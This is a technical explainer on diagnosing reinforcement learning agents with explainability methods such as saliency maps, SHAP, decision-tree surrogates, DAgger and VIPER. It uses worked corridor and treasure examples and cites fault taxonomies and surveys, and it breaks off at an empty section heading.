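# Using explainability methods to diagnose reinforcement learning agents during development

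## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and what a developer can ask about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Engineers have used it to train agents for Go, Atari games and robot control. A trained agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, and people can't tell from the network's weights why the agent turned left, for example. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that aims to make such agents understandable. During development, its methods can help a developer check whether a good score comes from the intended skill and trace unwanted behavior back to something in the training.

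### States, rewards and values

A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives of that state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and it may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the field's key concepts, warns that the standard notation often uses the symbol for state where the agent has only an observation. Though harmless in a textbook, this habit can lead a developer diagnosing odd behaviour to miss a possible explanation, that two different situations looked identical to the agent.

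At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its action from what it observes. It may always pick the same action in a given situation, or it may assign each action a probability and draw one at random. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return from time $t$ is

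$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

An agent at the start of a corridor can pick up a coin worth 1 with its first action, which ends the episode, or continue to a chest worth 2. Getting the chest takes three actions, and only the last earns a reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the coin gives a return of 1 and the chest gives $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$.

These two numbers are action values. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Here $Q(\text{start}, \text{coin}) = 1$ and $Q(\text{start}, \text{walk}) = 1.62$, assuming the agent keeps walking once it has set off. If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the value of the starting state is their average, 1.31. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, which is 0.31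 for walking and −0.31 for the coin.

The right choice depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the chest is worth 0.5 from where the agent stands, and the best policy takes the coin. Above about $\gamma = 0.71$, the best policy goes for the chest.

### DQN, PPO and A2C

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learns action values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fed a network the last four frames of a game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had it output one Q-value for every available action. Training repeatedly compares the network's estimate for an action with a target, which is the reward that followed plus $\gamma$ times the highest Q-value in the next state. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. In the corridor, the network learns a value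 of 2 for the last step, $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for the step before it, and $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$ for the first step, so the chest's value spreads back to the start. To make the agent explore, Mnih and colleagues made every action random at first and lowered the random share to 10% over the first million frames. They stored past experience in a memory and trained on random draws from it, because successive frames are too alike to learn from in order. The method needs a short list of actions to choose from, which makes it awkward for a robot arm with continuous joint movements.

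Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the action probabilities directly. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, a learned value estimate supplies the expected return, and the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Large steps can wreck a policy that was working. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore limited what a single round of updates can gain. Write $\rho$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$ for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

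$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the corridor agent that walks with probability 0.5 gains nothing in this round from pushing that probability past 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the same method with no limit at all averaged −0.39. There is a side effect that matters for diagnosis. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page, the policy typically becomes less random as training goes on, and it can get stuck on a mediocre solution that it found early.

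A2C, short for advantage actor-critic, is an older algorithm related to PPO that makes one unclipped update per batch of experience. Software libraries usually offer it as a separate algorithm, but Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, showed that it is PPO with particular settings. Before the first update on a batch, the old and new policies are the same, so $\rho = 1$, there is nothing to clip, and both methods compute the same gradient. They then gave PPO A2C's optimiser, learning rate and batch length, among other settings, and trained both with the same seed (the number that fixes a run's randomness) for 3,000 steps on a pole-balancing task. The two trained networks were identical. A comparison of "PPO" with "A2C" therefore compares two sets of settings, and any setting that differs could cause a difference between the agents.

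### What the developer chooses, and what the learning curve leaves out

The developer chooses the algorithm, its settings and the agent's inputs. Mnih and colleagues gave their network raw pixels, but noted that most earlier successes with images and speech had relied on hand-crafted features, meaning inputs computed by a rule the developer wrote, such as the distance to the nearest opponent. The developer also writes the reward function or uses a game's score as the reward, and may start with pretraining, which means training part or all of the network on other data or another objective, for instance on recordings of human play.

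These choices interact. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use the same learning rate for games with very different scores. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from telling a large reward from a small one. If a developer does the same in the corridor, the chest counts as 1, its discounted value falls to 0.81, and the best policy takes the coin, even though the developer's reward function still assigns the chest a reward of 2.

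Most developers watch training through a learning curve, a plot of average return per episode against training time. Suppose the corridor agent's curve, without discounting, flattens at 1, so the agent is evidently taking the coin. The discount factor may be too low, or the training code may clip rewards as above. PPO may have settled on the coin before the agent ever reached the chest. Pretraining on recordings of people who always took the coin could have left the agent so inclined to do the same that it hardly explored. The coin could also be the sensible choice. If the chest is to the left in half the episodes and to the right in the other half, the inputs omit the side, and a wrong turn ends the episode with nothing, then walking is worth half of 1.62, or 0.81, which is less than the coin's 1.

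All five problems can produce the same flat learning curve, but they need different fixes. Restoring the size of the rewards doesn't help an agent that is missing an input, and without that input, no discount factor below 1 makes it worthwhile for the agent to walk to the chest.

A curve that climbs to 2 is not much more informative. If the chest was always on the right during training, the agent may have learned only to walk to the right, and nobody would notice until someone moved the chest.

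*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining recurring behaviour, lists three general causes to consider when an agent does something undesired: it may have too little information about its environment, it may be generalising badly to situations unlike its training, or the behaviour may follow from the incentives it was given. An average return doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it can hide the behaviour altogether. In one of the paper's examples, a music recommender performs well, except that it answers 10% of queries with the same song. No single recommendation looks wrong, and the average return could still be good.

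Even as a measure of performance, the curve can lead to different conclusions depending on how it is summarised. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO, A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, with three runs each. By average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, which favours a strong finish, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

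A developer can learn more by changing a single choice and retraining, using several seeds both with and without the change. If the learning curves separate, that choice affects the score. The developer still doesn't know what the agent does differently, which explanations might show.

### Kinds of explanation

A developer can train a decision tree, a short program or a set of rules instead of a neural network, so that the policy is readable and serves as its own explanation. Post-hoc methods instead explain an unreadable policy after it has been trained. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable model to an opaque one. Diagnosing a neural agent often requires a post-hoc method. Training a decision tree from scratch would produce a different agent, which may not have the fault.

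Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the agent braked at a particular moment, while a global explanation describes the whole policy, including when the agent brakes in general. The boundary is loose, since anyone with a readable policy can use it to find the reason for any single action. The danger in debugging is mistaking a local explanation for a global one, because a convincing account of one braking event may depend on details of that street and that moment.

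Four kinds of tool do most of the work in diagnosis.

A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate a trained policy. The developer records what the agent observed and did over many episodes, fits a decision tree, for example, to those records, and reads the tree. The tree's fidelity is how closely it matches the agent. People measure fidelity in several ways, and the results don't always agree.

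A decision rule is a statement that the agent takes or avoids an action under certain conditions, such as "takes the coin whenever it is within one step". A developer can extract rules from a surrogate or from recorded behaviour. Rules are useful because a developer can test each one by looking for states in which its prediction fails.

Developers can use counterfactuals to answer two kinds of "what if" questions. A counterfactual state is a changed version of a state, used to see whether the agent would act differently. For example, a developer could move the chest one step closer and check whether the agent still takes the coin. A counterfactual outcome is what would have happened if the agent had taken another action in the same state.

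Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an action or value estimate. One common method is to alter parts of the input and measure how much the policy's output changes. For agents that work from images, the result is usually a saliency map, an image that highlights the influential pixels.

In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) group explanation methods by whether they point to features of the observation, critical moments in an episode, items of training data, or the model itself. Methods that point to training data seem closest to what a developer needs, because they estimate how much a stored experience shaped the policy, but they are hard to get right. Cheng and colleagues report that influence functions, a prominent technique of this kind, have performed poorly on large language models.

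Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers that explain a whole policy, 105 that explain a single action and 11 that explain one episode. Only 17, about one in twenty, explain why the policy developed as it did during training, which is the developer's question. In practice, developers will mostly have to answer it indirectly, by explaining agents trained in different ways and comparing the explanations. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found no consensus on how to define or evaluate explainability, and Saulières still finds no agreed way to classify the methods.

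### Developers, users and regulators

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) distinguish explanations for debugging, which takes place before release and again after something has gone wrong, from explanations for teaming, in which people work alongside an agent in use. They point out that an explanation built to help a researcher find faulty behaviour will not help an end user judge how far to trust the agent.

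Unlike others who may want an agent explained, a developer can replay a state, alter an input, inspect the training code and train the agent again. An explanation for a developer can be long and technical, provided it identifies something that can be changed. It should also be able to reveal problems in an agent that scores well.

A passenger in a self-driving car needs a short explanation, in time to decide whether to rely on the car or take over. A decision tree with 200 branches would be no use to them, nor would information about the car's discount factor, which they cannot change.

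The work of regulators and developers overlaps. Gyevnar and Towers count both checking a system against laws and regulations and investigating faults after release as debugging. But a regulator is typically judging somebody else's system, so it has more reason to ask for records and for an explanation that outsiders can check. A regulator may also be satisfied once it knows that the system broke a rule and who is accountable, while the developer still has to work out whether to change the reward, the inputs or the pretraining.

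Gyevnar and Towers propose judging explanations by whether they change what people do. By that standard, a useful explanation would lead a developer to try a better repair than the learning curve alone would have suggested. Few methods have been tested with people at all, let alone by that standard. Of the 238 explainability papers Saulières counted, 55 include a user study, and 55 compare their method's explanations with those of another method.

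## Turning unexpected behaviour into a testable question

Suppose a developer notices that an agent, like the one in the corridor, keeps taking a small reward nearby and ignoring a larger one further on. People can find a plausible story in almost any saliency map or decision tree, so it is safer for the developer to hold off on running an explanation method until they have confirmed that the behaviour is real, listed its possible causes, and worked out what they would expect to see if each cause were right. They can then choose an explanation that would look different depending on the cause.

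### Reproducing the behaviour

The developer should save the network weights and the starting state, replay the episode, and count how often the behaviour occurs over many episodes. The way the agent picks its actions in these replays also matters, because if the policy sampled its actions in training and the evaluation code always takes the most probable one, the agent may do worse in evaluation for that reason alone. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), a study of faults that developers have reported in reinforcement learning projects, lists both this mismatch and its reverse.

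Retraining with the same seed may not produce the same agent. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) found that a seed no longer reproduced a run once they moved the environment to another machine. Two builds of the same physics simulator differed in the last bit at the first step.

The records need checking as well. Gou and Lu trained PPO on four simulated control tasks while corrupting the data passed between the environment and the training code, for example by replacing a reward with zero or with the previous step's reward. Checking the learning curve for a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless they corrupted every value. When they zeroed every reward on Pendulum, a task whose best possible return is 0, the log showed a perfect 0, but the policies' actual returns were between −1,196 and −1,639.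 Recording every step in both the environment and the training code and comparing the two records caught all 585 faulty runs on which they tried it. On Pendulum, this added a median of 3% to training time.

Most of these faults did little harm to the final policy, so the more likely danger is that a developer tries to explain behaviour that never happened. Gou and Lu describe a bug in version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, that in one mode omits the first reward of nearly every episode from the log. An agent that collects a treasure on its first step would appear to earn nothing, and no explanation of its policy would reveal the bug.

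### Listing the possible causes

Published fault taxonomies are useful mainly for suggesting causes a developer wouldn't have thought of. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) presented the first one for deep reinforcement learning. It sorts 27 real faults specific to the field, found by reviewing 761 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues, into 11 types. These types concern how the program steps and resets the environment, how the agent explores, how the code updates the networks, and what the output layer produces. In one typical post, a DQN agent was stuck at a low reward on a pole-balancing task because the code always took the action the network rated highest and never a random one. In the paper's survey of 19 practitioners, 63% had encountered this fault, missing exploration, and rated it both major and hard to fix, a higher score than any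 other type received.

The list omits reward design. Three of the practitioners mentioned how the problem is formulated, including the reward function, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not consider this directly related to program faults. Excluding it may be reasonable for software engineers, but it leaves out some of the first things to suspect when an agent prefers the wrong reward.

Thomas and colleagues identified more fault types, 48 in all, from 2,787 posts. They concentrated on developers who use an established library rather than write the algorithm themselves. The faults include a badly chosen discount factor, rewards that the developer rescaled unnecessarily or failed to rescale, poor state features, and too little training. The team kept only six of the 11 earlier types, partly because some of the others arise only when people write an algorithm from scratch. Neither taxonomy has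 a category for pretraining, so a developer who used it has to add it as a possible cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook with a chapter on common failures, also suggests checking the simulator and the evaluation protocol.

The counts in these taxonomies are a poor guide to how likely each cause is, because people post questions when something has visibly gone wrong. A fault that leaves the score looking good will rarely produce a post, but explanations ought to be most useful for faults of that kind.

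Some tools diagnose faults from symptoms without explaining the policy. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents one that monitors training and issues warnings with suggested fixes. On 11 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, it diagnosed the fault in 83% of cases, and 15 practitioners found 3.6 times as many faults with it as by manual debugging. Explanation methods have to compete with such tools. But a symptom can have several causes, or none worth fixing. For example, the tool checks whether an agent repeats the same sequence of actions across episodes, which may mean that it is stuck on a mediocre solution, but an excellent agent in a small grid with a fixed start also takes the same path every time.

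### Working out what each cause predicts

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark that includes a small grid with treasures worth 10 and 1, in which they plan to plant known faults. In a simplified version, used here for illustration, the agent starts one step from the small treasure and four steps from the large one, and the episode ends when it reaches either. With the same discounting as in the corridor, a treasure with reward $r$ that is $d$ steps away is worth $r\,\gamma^{\,d-1}$, so the small one is always worth 1 from the start. The value of the large one depends on the discount factor and on whether the training code clips rewards to 1.

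| Agent | Discount | Large treasure's reward in training | Large treasure's value at the start | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.99 | 10 | 9.70 | Large |
| Short-sighted | 0.3 | 10 | 0.27 | Small |
| Clipped rewards | 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | Small |
| Both faults | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 | Small |

The short-sighted agent and the clipped agent take the same path and earn the same return, but they need different fixes. The short-sighted agent, whose rewards are intact, goes to the large treasure if its discount factor is raised above about 0.46, but no discount factor below 1 sends the clipped agent there.

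The last row can mislead a developer who tests repairs one by one. If an agent has both faults, neither raising the discount factor nor removing the clipping will have a visible effect on its own. A developer who undoes each repair before trying the next will therefore wrongly rule out both causes. Changing one thing at a time is still a good habit, provided that plausible repairs stay in place. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a project that made a single change per version, which let the developers tie each fix to one cause. Training stopped collapsing, but the model still wasn't solving meaningfully more of the software bugs it was supposed to fix.

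An agent might also take the small treasure because it never found the large one. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows how easily people confuse this with a badly written reward. In a 5 × 5 grid with a goal worth 10, Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from a penalty to +5, and the agents ended up in a pit in all ten seeds. The same thing happened with +20. Jueng computed the best possible policy for each set of rewards and found that the one for +5 still went to the goal. The pit becomes the best destination only when its reward exceeds about 7.77, so the agents were exploiting a bad reward at +20 but not at +5, a case Jueng had initially misread. At +5, they kept falling into a nearby pit, which ended the episode before they could discover anything better.

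The same calculation helps with the treasures. The developer first computes the best policy from the environment's own rewards and the discount factor in the settings. For the short-sighted agent, that policy takes the small treasure, so the agent is behaving optimally for its settings. For the clipped agent and the agent that explored too little to find the large treasure, the best policy goes to the large treasure, so something went wrong in training. The developer then repeats the calculation with the rewards as the training code processes them. The result matches the clipped agent's behaviour but not the other agent's.

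Nobody can compute the best policy for a large task, so the developer has to examine the agent itself. A saliency map that highlights the small treasure would be consistent with all of these causes. A decision tree fitted to episodes from this one start would not distinguish them either, because its only rule would be to take the small treasure. The explanation has to cover situations in which the causes lead to different actions, such as moving the large treasure closer, which separates the short-sighted agent from the clipped one.

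It helps to write the claim in a form that a test could refute. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends this for saliency maps. In its format, a claim names the salient object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. Of the 46 claims the paper collected from work that used saliency maps to explain agents, only three came with further experimental evidence.

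Atrey and colleagues found that in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way around. They then altered the score in several ways. The agent's performance fell by very different amounts depending on the alteration, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The agent did depend on the score somehow, but the saliency maps couldn't show which alterations would hurt its performance.

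### Controls

The most important control is to train several seeds per condition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs on a simulated running task that differed only in their seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Seeds can also affect measures of what an agent's behaviour depends on. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on agents that can decline to act, uses such a measure to compare two reward objectives. For one objective, three seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so training only the second seed would have given the wrong direction for the effect.

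In the treasure grid, the two treasures differ in value by only 0.03 for the clipped agent, so a small error in its value estimates could send it to the large one. A developer who trained only one clipped agent might get such a run and conclude that clipping was harmless. The short-sighted agent, with a difference of 0.73, should be much more consistent across runs.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect and how much runs vary. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives guidelines for working it out. Thomas and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, with a fault planted in one agent of each pair. Both agents in a pair had the same seed, so they trained on the same sequence of starting situations, which removed one source of noise from the comparison.

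The developer should also explain all agents on the same fixed set of states, including some that only one of them would normally reach. If each agent is explained on its own episodes, some of the difference between the explanations will come from where the agents went. The faulty treasure agents, for example, see only the start before their episode ends, while the healthy agent passes through three more cells.

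Where possible, the agents should have similar returns, because otherwise a difference between their explanations may mostly reflect a difference in skill. Measured in the environment's own rewards, the short-sighted and clipped agents both have a return of 1, while the healthy agent has a return of 10. An early checkpoint of the healthy agent, saved before it learned to reach the large treasure, would be closer in return but would have had less training, so there may be no perfect comparison.

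Saved checkpoints also show when a behaviour appeared. If early versions of the agent sometimes reached the large treasure and later ones stopped going there, a complete failure to explore can't be the cause.

Finally, someone should try to diagnose the fault without any explanation, using only the code, settings and logs, and write down the answer. Rachum and colleagues include this step in their proposed benchmark, where a language model does the debugging and an explanation method gets credit only for improving on the result without it. They have no results yet, but predict that at least one method will make the diagnosis worse for some fault by reporting something true about the agent but unrelated to the cause. In the treasure example, a developer who opens the settings file will notice the discount factor of 0.3 within a minute, so a later explanation that points to short-sightedness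 adds nothing.

### Identical behaviour, different attributions

Explanations of two agents can differ even when the agents behave identically. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs with a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. They then trained 100 neural networks to copy the policy's actions from the same data, changing only the random seed.

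Passengers appear at random locations, so watching some episodes can't prove that two networks behave identically. Gross and colleagues used a verification tool that starts from the first state, gets the network's action, adds every possible next state and its probability, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The resulting Markov chain contains every state the taxi can reach under that policy and the probability of each move. If two networks have the same chain, they take the same action in every state they can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 shared one chain, and all 82 complete the five jobs with certainty.

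Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten inputs for each network by how strongly a small change in each would affect the output. Fuel came second for some networks and third for others, and one coordinate of the passenger's destination ranged from sixth to ninth. The paper lists 21 of the networks, which have nine different rankings between them, but the same five inputs fill the top five places in all nine.

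In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for models that fit the data equally well but give different impressions of which variables matter. Reinforcement learning agents can show the same effect. Suppose a developer trains one taxi agent with PPO and one with DQN, and fuel is the second most important feature for the PPO agent but the third for the DQN agent. A change of seed can produce the same difference, so one run of each algorithm can't show whether PPO makes the agent rely more on fuel. The developer needs several runs per algorithm to see whether the rankings differ more between algorithms than between runs of the same algorithm.

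The networks in this study learned by copying, and they all used the same data. In reinforcement learning, each run also gathers its own experience, so differences between seeds could well be larger, though Gross and colleagues didn't test that. They also used only one attribution measure, and networks that differ on one measure may look alike on another.

The hidden differences matter once the task changes. Gross and colleagues took five networks that behaved identically over five jobs but had different rankings, and tested them on seven. Two never completed all seven, one always did, and the other two succeeded with probabilities of 0.18 and 0.94. A decision tree fitted to their behaviour over five jobs could not have predicted this, because all five networks would have produced the same data. The attributions did differ, but the study doesn't establish which differences in ranking go with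 which failures, so a developer couldn't have used them to pick the network that would succeed.

### Explaining an agent that has barely trained

Attributions can also change with training time. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used PPO to train a controller for a factory's compressed-air system. Its inputs were the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. They measured each input's influence with SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates how much the output changes when an input joins various combinations of the others. In a setup with three compressors, the level of compressor 1 was the most influential input after only five training iterations, but pressure was the most influential once the controller was trained.

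Bezold and colleagues conclude that explanations are informative only once the policy performs reasonably well. The contrast is a little weaker than this suggests, because SHAP also ranked compressor 1 above the first forecast value for the trained controller in the same setup. The main change is that pressure overtook compressor 1.

The paper's conclusion also seems too strong for debugging. An early explanation reveals little about how to run compressors well. But if SHAP describes the network correctly at that stage, the network responds more to compressor 1 than to pressure, and the developer has learned that it doesn't yet use pressure properly. Bezold and colleagues write that the early analysis "incorrectly" identified the compressor level as the most relevant input, but the analysis may have correctly described an agent that was relying on the wrong input.

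Developers mostly want to diagnose agents that perform badly, so a rule against explaining such agents would exclude cases like the short-sighted treasure hunter. Rejecting explanations because they look implausible is also risky, because it could exclude correct ones. For example, the correct finding that the clipped agent ignores the size of a treasure would look absurd to anyone who knows the game.

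It is unclear why compressor 1 ranked first. Bezold and colleagues present a single early checkpoint, as an illustration. A developer could compute the same attributions for several seeds, before training, after five iterations and at later checkpoints. If a different input ranks first in each seed early on, but pressure ranks first in all of them later, the early ranking was probably left over from the random starting weights. If compressor 1 ranks first in every seed, the cause is more likely systematic, such as how the developer scaled that input, and worth finding before training continues.

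## Copying a policy into a decision tree or another readable model

A surrogate, or readable copy of an agent's policy, can show how the agent uses its inputs, whereas feature attributions such as SHAP only rank the inputs by influence. For example, if a driving agent's surrogate brakes whenever an obstacle is within four metres, a developer can consider whether that threshold is sensible.

A developer needs only records of the agent's observations and actions to fit a surrogate, so the method works whatever algorithm trained the agent. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in a leaf with an action. CART, the standard algorithm for fitting one, starts with all the records and tries every input and threshold that would divide them in two. It keeps the split that leaves the actions within each group least mixed, then splits each group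 the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity. For two actions it is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of records with the first action, so it is 0 when all the records have the same action and 0.5 when they divide evenly.

### Training the copy on its own mistakes

A skilled agent rarely gets into trouble, so records of its episodes contain few examples of how to recover. When a copy fitted only to those records makes a small mistake, it can reach a state unlike any in its data and make more mistakes there. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the agent visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps when it acts by itself. With 100 steps and an error rate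 of one in a thousand, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes per episode if it stayed on the agent's path, but could make as many as 10 if it strayed.

Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart by copying a human player, on a track the kart could fall off. More laps of data didn't help, because the player's laps were very similar and the controller couldn't learn from them how to recover. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a copy of a planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its data didn't cover what to do right next to an obstacle.

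Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer fits a first copy to the agent's records and lets that copy play some episodes. For every state the copy reaches, the developer records the action the agent would have taken there. The developer then adds these records to the old ones, fits a new copy to all of them, and repeats the process. On the kart track, the copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. A human expert would have to label these states by hand, but a trained network can label them with very little computation.

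*Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in copying reinforcement learning agents. An agent that is good at balancing a pendulum swings it up quickly and holds it there, so nearly all its records come from a small region around the top. Trees of up to ten levels solved five of seven control tasks when trained only on the agents' own episodes, and all seven when trained with an iterative method much like DAgger.

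Even a developer who will only read the tree and never run it needs those extra states. Without them, the tree's predictions away from the agent's usual path are guesses, and a developer will want to know about those situations when an agent fails after a disturbance.

The agent's choices can also be arbitrary in states far from its path. In MountainCar, a task where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, Engelhardt and colleagues found a DQN agent that would accelerate right throughout one corner of the state space that its episodes never reached. When they fitted trees to states drawn at random from a box around the visited ones, some of the states came from that corner, and the shallow trees did badly. DAgger avoids much of this problem because it adds only states that some version of the copy has reached.

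### VIPER's weighting

DAgger counts every recorded state equally, though a wrong action costs far more in some states than in others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which takes the cost into account. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent for several episodes and record each state with the agent's action.
2. Give each recorded state $s$ the weight $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$. For a DQN agent, this is the gap between the best and the worst action values.
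3. Draw a new dataset from the records, choosing each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART.
5. Let the tree play several episodes, record the states it reaches with the agent's action for each, add them to the earlier records and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the tree that performs best in testing. For Pong, a table-tennis video game, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

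The weighting can change even the first split. Take an invented agent that runs along a corridor and can either walk or jump. It jumps to collect coins, which are worth little, and to clear pits, which end the episode. The developer has 100 records:

| Situation | Records | Agent's action | Value of jumping | Value of walking | Weight per record | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin overhead | 20 | Jump | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 2 |
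| Pit ahead | 5 | Jump | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10 | 50 |
| Neither | 75 | Walk | 10.0 − 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

Suppose CART first splits on whether there is a coin. One group then has 20 records, all jumps. The other has 80, of which 5 are jumps, so its impurity is $2 \times \frac{5}{80} \times \frac{75}{80} = 0.117$. Averaged over all 100 records, the impurity is 0.094. The same calculation for a first split on pits, and for both splits with the weights, gives:

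| First split | Impurity, unweighted | Impurity, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Coin overhead? | **0.094** | 0.219 |
| Pit ahead? | 0.316 | **0.053** |

CART picks the lower number, so the unweighted tree splits on coins first and the weighted tree splits on pits first. If the developer allows only one split, the unweighted tree matches the agent in 95 of the 100 records but walks into every pit. The weighted tree matches it in only 80 but survives. Bastani and colleagues prove that the contrast can be far more extreme. In their example task, one copy disagrees with the agent in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward, while another agrees in almost every state and earns nothing.

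In practice, the weighting makes trees much smaller. To get a perfect score on Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 7,967 nodes (tests and leaves together) using DAgger, but only 769 using VIPER.

The weights have a drawback for debugging, though, because they come from the agent's own value estimates. The earlier agent whose training code clipped all rewards to 1 values the small treasure at 1 and the large one at 0.97. If those are its only two choices, the starting state gets a weight of just 0.03, although the gap is 8.7 by the environment's real rewards. VIPER would therefore give one of its lowest weights to the decision that reveals the fault. It could also drop a frequent habit that loses little reward each time, like the music recommender's repeated song. Fitting one tree with the weights and one without takes little extra work, and any branch that appears in only one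 of them is worth checking.

PPO doesn't learn action values, so Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then measures how sure the policy is, which can be quite different from how much the choice of action affects the return. For example, a state with two actions gets a weight of 4.6 when the policy takes one of them with probability 0.99, even if both lead to the same return. The trees VIPER makes from a DQN agent and a PPO agent may differ for this reason alone, so comparing the agents using unweighted trees is safer.

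### Linear models

A linear model gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and picks the action with the highest score. A logistic model turns such scores into probabilities, which suits an agent that chooses at random. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a linear policy for MountainCar, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity:

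$$\text{left: } 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$$
$$\text{coast: } -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$$
$$\text{right: } -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car rolling left at $v = -0.02$ gets scores of 0.71 for accelerating left, −0.98 for not accelerating and 0.27 for accelerating right, so it accelerates left. When it rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it accelerates right. The policy accelerates the car in the direction it is already moving.

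The weights are easy to misread. Those on velocity are far larger than those on position, but much of the difference comes from the units, since velocity never exceeds 0.07 and position runs from −1.2 to 0.6. Engelhardt and colleagues tested importance more directly by changing one weight at a time and measuring the return. In a pole-balancing task, setting the weight on the cart's velocity to zero did not lower the return. In many of the other weighted sums they examined, the largest weight did not belong to the most important input.

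A linear model also assumes that an input changes each score in the same direction everywhere. If an agent speeds up near an opponent when attacking and slows down near one when defending, the two effects can cancel, making the distance to the opponent seem irrelevant. A tree can represent both behaviors with one extra split.

Oblique trees combine the two kinds of model by testing a weighted sum at each split. They can be very small. Engelhardt and colleagues solved LunarLander, a task with eight inputs, using an oblique tree with two levels and 31 parameters, while no ordinary tree of up to ten levels solved it. But such tests are hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge, because a sum of a height, a speed and an angle has no physical meaning. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by contrast, presents oblique trees, written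 out as programs, as models that people can explain and edit.

### Policy graphs and the rebuilt agent

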